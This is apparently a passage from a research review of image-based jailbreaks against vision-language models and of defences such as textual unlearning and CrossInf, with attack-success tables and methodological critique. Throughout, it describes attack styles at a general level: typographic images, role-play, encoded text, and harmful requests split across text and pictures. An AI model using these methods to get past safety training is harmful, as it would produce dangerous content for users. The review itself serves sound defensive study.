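Omni-models don't quite show whether the gap would arise in a model that learned from text and images together from the beginning. According to Chen and colleagues, developers usually still start with a language model, keep it frozen while they train the audio components, and only then train everything together.

Llama 4 is a better test because Meta described it at its 2025 release as natively multimodal, with text, images and video combined in pretraining. OpenAI has also said that it trained GPT-4o end to end on text, images and audio. If those descriptions are right, *Beyond Text* found a large gap in one jointly trained family of models and a smaller one in another, so joint training does not seem to remove the gap by itself. It is unclear whether joint training narrows the gap, because none of these studies compares a jointly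 trained model with an otherwise similar one built around a finished language model. Later safety training could also account for much of the difference between Llama 4 and GPT-4o.

All of these figures come from researchers outside the companies that made the models, not from the system cards in which leading laboratories report their own safety tests. Readers could learn little about the cross-modal gap from a laboratory's refusal rate on harmful requests with images unless the laboratory also reported the rate for the same requests in text.

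## Can text-only training close the gap, and how should multimodal models be aligned?

The best evidence that training on text can close much of the gap comes from Shayegani's own group. In *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) trained the language backbones of two vision-language models on text alone, then attacked the full models with images. On the *Jailbreak in Pieces* requests, the attack success rate, as measured with Llama Guard, fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 54.9% to 2.1% on LLaVA-1.6. These results are hard to reconcile with the strong reading of Shayegani's claim, that no text-only training could close the gap.

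### How textual unlearning works

Machine unlearning began as a way to remove particular training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch. Textual unlearning uses the same idea to make a whole type of answer unlikely. The training data consist of harmful requests paired with harmful answers, along with ordinary questions, all in text. Training adjusts the backbone to lower a total loss made up of three terms:

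L = −0.5 · L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer, so it is large when the model is unlikely to give that answer. The minus sign in front of it means training pushes it up. L_refuse is the same quantity for a stock refusal, and training pushes it down, which makes refusals more likely. L_keep is the KL divergence between the original and current models' outputs on ordinary questions. A low L_keep means the model's ordinary answers stay close to the original ones.

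L_harm has no upper limit, so on its own it could push the model into writing nonsense. The other two terms counteract this.

The supervised fine-tuning that Chakraborty and colleagues used for comparison keeps L_refuse, drops L_harm, and replaces L_keep with training on the original model's answers to ordinary questions.

### What the training achieved

Chakraborty and colleagues compared textual unlearning with three methods that used images. Two trained on FigStep's typographic images, and the third used JailBreakV, a more varied collection of image-text attacks from eight sources. All four methods changed only small adapters in the backbone. The table shows attack success on the *Jailbreak in Pieces* requests.

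| Training | LLaVA-1.5, Llama Guard | LLaVA-1.6, Llama Guard | LLaVA-1.5, human raters | Training hours, LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 54.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Textual unlearning | 7.5% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 2.2 |
| Multimodal unlearning on FigStep | 28.5% | 26.8% | 16.2% | 14.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on FigStep | 61.1% | 53.3% | 32.7% | 13.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on JailBreakV | 7.9% | 4.9% | 19.2% | 14.3 |

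Textual unlearning also reduced harmful answers to plain text requests, from 16.2% to 6.0% on LLaVA-1.5. The rates for text and image requests were far apart before training and close together afterwards, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of requests came from different collections.

The method took about a sixth of the training time of the others. The saving is small in absolute terms, since even the slowest method needed less than 15 hours on one graphics card. Avoiding the work of collecting image-text examples probably matters more, and the training times don't include that work.

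Ordinary performance held up fairly well, with accuracy on questions about pictures staying within half a percentage point on both models. For longer answers, LLaVA-1.5's average score from a reward model that predicts human preferences fell from 0.49 to 0.31 on held-out text questions and from −0.31 to −0.48 on instructions about pictures. LLaVA-1.6's scores barely changed. None of these measures counts refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, an obvious risk with a method that rewards refusing.

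### Was it the text or the unlearning?

Chakraborty and colleagues give two reasons for the result. First, inputs of every modality reach the language backbone, so a change there should affect them all. Second, a model that has written a few harmful words tends to continue in the same direction, and they argue that supervised fine-tuning does little to stop it. L_harm covers every word of the harmful answer, so unlearning should teach the model to turn away from it partway through.

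The shared backbone can't be the whole explanation, because any refusals LLaVA-1.5 had already learned from text were also in its backbone and did little to stop these attacks. The evidence that the model stops partway through a harmful answer consists mainly of printed examples. A direct test would start the model's answer with harmful words and measure how often it stopped complying.

The FigStep comparison suggests that the training objective matters. With the same images, attack success on LLaVA-1.5 was 28.5% after unlearning and 61.1% after supervised fine-tuning. But supervised fine-tuning on the more varied JailBreakV data lowered the rate to 7.9%, almost level with textual unlearning. More varied data may therefore achieve much of what unlearning does.

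Textual unlearning has a clearer lead over that method in the human ratings, 7.7% to 19.2%. But each rater judged only 252 answers across all the settings and three test sets, according to an appendix in the preprint by Chakraborty and colleagues. If the answers were divided evenly among them, each percentage is based on about 17 answers, and the lead is a difference of about two answers.

The main table omits supervised fine-tuning on the same text data. The preprint's appendix lists "textual SFT" among the settings that the raters judged, but gives no results for it. The researchers did not try unlearning on JailBreakV. Without those two results, we can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the objective. The experiment shows that a model can learn to resist these image attacks without any image examples, but not that text is the better kind of training data.

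In the abstract, the researchers go further and state that unlearning with multimodal data "offers no potential benefits". But they tested multimodal unlearning only with FigStep, a small set of images in a single format, and compared it with unlearning on a much broader text dataset. They attribute the weaker multimodal results to poor coverage.

It is also unclear how much the model needed to understand the pictures. One example printed in *Jailbreak in Pieces* is about smuggling the pictured objects onto a plane, which is suspicious whatever the picture shows. A model could learn from text to refuse that. The photograph of cleaning products is harder because the user's question isn't suspicious. Text-only training might help if the model already recognizes the danger in the photograph, but it can't teach the model to recognize it. Chakraborty and colleagues did not report on such cases,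 and they leave open whether their method withstands images with specially optimized pixels.

### Does the result hold with other kinds of fusion?

LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 connect the vision encoder to the backbone in much the same way. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied the same three-term loss to LLaVA-1.5 and to two models that make this connection differently, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. InstructBLIP compresses each picture into 32 vectors before passing it to the backbone. IDEFICS has extra layers throughout the backbone that bring in information from the picture.

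Text unlearning carried over to FigStep images in all three models. The share of answers with no stock refusal phrase fell from between 86% and 97% before training to under 5% afterwards. Llama Guard classified at most 0.4% of the answers as unsafe after training, but for IDEFICS this is little evidence of improvement, because the rate was only 0.3% before training.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. When Balaji and colleagues trained the models on image-text attacks from JailBreakV and tested them on 72 text requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 36% to 14% on LLaVA-1.5, from 15% to 3% on InstructBLIP and from 32% to 10% on IDEFICS.

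Part of this asymmetry may come from the tests. The FigStep images all use one format, while the text requests range from blunt demands to academic questions about industrial explosives, some of which a model could reasonably answer. The JailBreakV training examples contain both text and images, so this isn't a clean comparison of learning from images with learning from text.

### How much did typographic images recover?

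Balaji and colleagues then tested the text-trained models on more varied typographic images, in 11 styles including role-play, other languages and encoded text. They report that 58% to 69% of the suppressed behaviour returned, but also give 19.2% for the same kind of attack. Both results come from models after ordinary text unlearning. The higher range covers all three models and counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase, whereas 19.2% is the share of InstructBLIP's answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe.

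| Model | Not refused after text unlearning | Unsafe after text unlearning, Llama Guard | Not refused with CrossInf, best setting on this test | Not refused with CrossInf, setting from the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 16.3% | 47.1% | 62.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7% | 19.2% | 13.5% | 63.5% |
| IDEFICS | 64.4% | 39.4% | 3.8% | 22.1% |

The true rate of harmful answers probably lies between the two measures. Searching for refusal phrases overstates the rate because it counts confused or repetitive output as a successful attack. Llama Guard undercounts harmful answers, and in the human evaluation it missed 74% of the unsafe answers that models gave after unlearning.

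"Recovered" is also a stronger word than the data support. The results don't include how the original models responded to these images, so we don't know how much behaviour the training had suppressed. They also don't include the same requests in plain text. A model that answers an encoded or role-played request in a picture might answer it in writing too, in which case the weakness would lie in the unlearning generally and not in the move from text to images. (Balaji and colleagues give the number of images as 90, but most of the percentages are impossible with 90 images and would fit 104.)

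Still, the test shows that good results on one typographic format don't guarantee good results on others. Balaji and colleagues call the unlearning "shallow", meaning that it changes the model's typical outputs without erasing the underlying knowledge. Their measurements of LLaVA-1.5 fit that description, since its internal representations of harmful pictures hardly changed even though it refused FigStep images far more often.

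### CrossInf

As a remedy, Balaji and colleagues propose CrossInf, which applies unlearning only to selected parts of the backbone. Before training, it estimates how strongly each part links the text examples to the model's behaviour on a small sample of images. It then trains the highest-scoring parts and freezes the rest. A developer therefore needs a few images to select the parts, but the model is never trained on them.

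With CrossInf, Llama Guard flagged no unsafe answers to the varied typographic images at the settings in the table, but the results on the refusal measure were less favorable. For this test, Balaji and colleagues trained whichever share of the backbone worked best for each model. With the settings from their main experiments, LLaVA-1.5 improved only slightly and InstructBLIP got worse.

Some of the apparent safety may also come from broken output. After a related CrossInf run, LLaVA-1.5 answered some harmful text requests by repeating the question or repeatedly saying that it didn't know. Such answers are harmless, but a model that gives them has not learned to refuse properly. CrossInf looks promising on IDEFICS, but the case for it on the other two models is weak.

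### Text data or image-text data?

Shayegani's recommendations have changed along with the evidence. In 2023, *Jailbreak in Pieces* called for alignment across modalities and, in its appendix, for a large multimodal dataset. In 2024, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues instead recommended a diverse text-only dataset covering many harmful concepts, which they expected to work better than high-quality multimodal data. They softened their claim that multimodal unlearning has "no advantage" over textual unlearning, in the preprint's introduction, to "little advantage" in the published one.

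By 2025, Shayegani and co-authors were recommending unified alignment methods and had added images back to the training data. They were studying failures caused by unfamiliar encoder layers and misplaced images, which text examples can't reproduce.

These recommendations can be reconciled. Broad text data is a sensible starting point because it is cheap and already exists, and refusals learned from it can carry over to images. Image-text examples are most useful where text can't represent the problem, as with the cleaning products. More typographic copies of requests that the text data already covers would probably help less, except in formats where testing shows the model is weak.

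A developer also needs harmless examples in both forms. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse any request that comes with a picture of a knife, even a question about how to sharpen it.

### Which weights should developers train?

All the remedies in Shayegani's papers train only the backbone. Balaji and colleagues compared that with other choices by training different parts of each model on JailBreakV's image-text attacks and testing each version on held-out attacks from the same collection. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe.

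| Part trained | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Vision encoder | 45.7% | 17.5% | 23.9% |
| Fusion layers | 36.3% | 38.0% | 6.5% |
| Language backbone | 1.9% | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| Fusion layers and backbone | 2.1% | 42.0% | 4.5% |

Training the backbone worked best by far on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. On IDEFICS, training the fusion layers worked about as well. Training both together worked very poorly on InstructBLIP, although the paper's text describes the result as identical to that of training the backbone alone.

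Balaji and colleagues put more weight on a different finding, that changing the encoder or fusion layers did not improve safety on text requests. This is expected, at least on LLaVA-1.5, because a request without an image never passes through those parts. The finding is therefore not a reason to avoid training them to handle images.

Other proposals change how the model represents images. Xu and colleagues, for example, matched images more closely to their captions. This could complement refusal training in the backbone, since a model can't refuse a danger it doesn't recognize. Retraining the encoder might also disable images that an attacker prepared with the public version of CLIP. It would help less against images of legible text, because the encoder is supposed to pass on the words.

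For most developers, the backbone is the best place to start. The evidence for freezing everything else is weaker, because it comes from one unlearning method tested on three small, older models.

### Fusion and testing

Balaji and colleagues argue that tighter fusion helps safety training carry over from images to text, and that a simple projection layer like LLaVA-1.5's limits this transfer. Their results don't yet justify choosing a model's design on that basis. The three models they compare, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, also have different encoders and training histories, and the results varied a lot between runs. In two experiments that trained the same part of IDEFICS on the same data, the model failed to refuse 32% of text requests in one and 4% in the other. That difference is nearly as large as the one between LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which the researchers attribute to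 fusion.

Until someone repeats the comparison with otherwise identical models, developers will have to test whichever design they choose. A useful test would present the same requests in text and in images, and would include several typographic styles, text-image pairs that are dangerous only in combination, and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Developers should keep some of these forms out of the training data. Human raters should check a sample of the answers, particularly after unlearning, when Llama Guard and searches for refusal phrases can give very different results for the same model.
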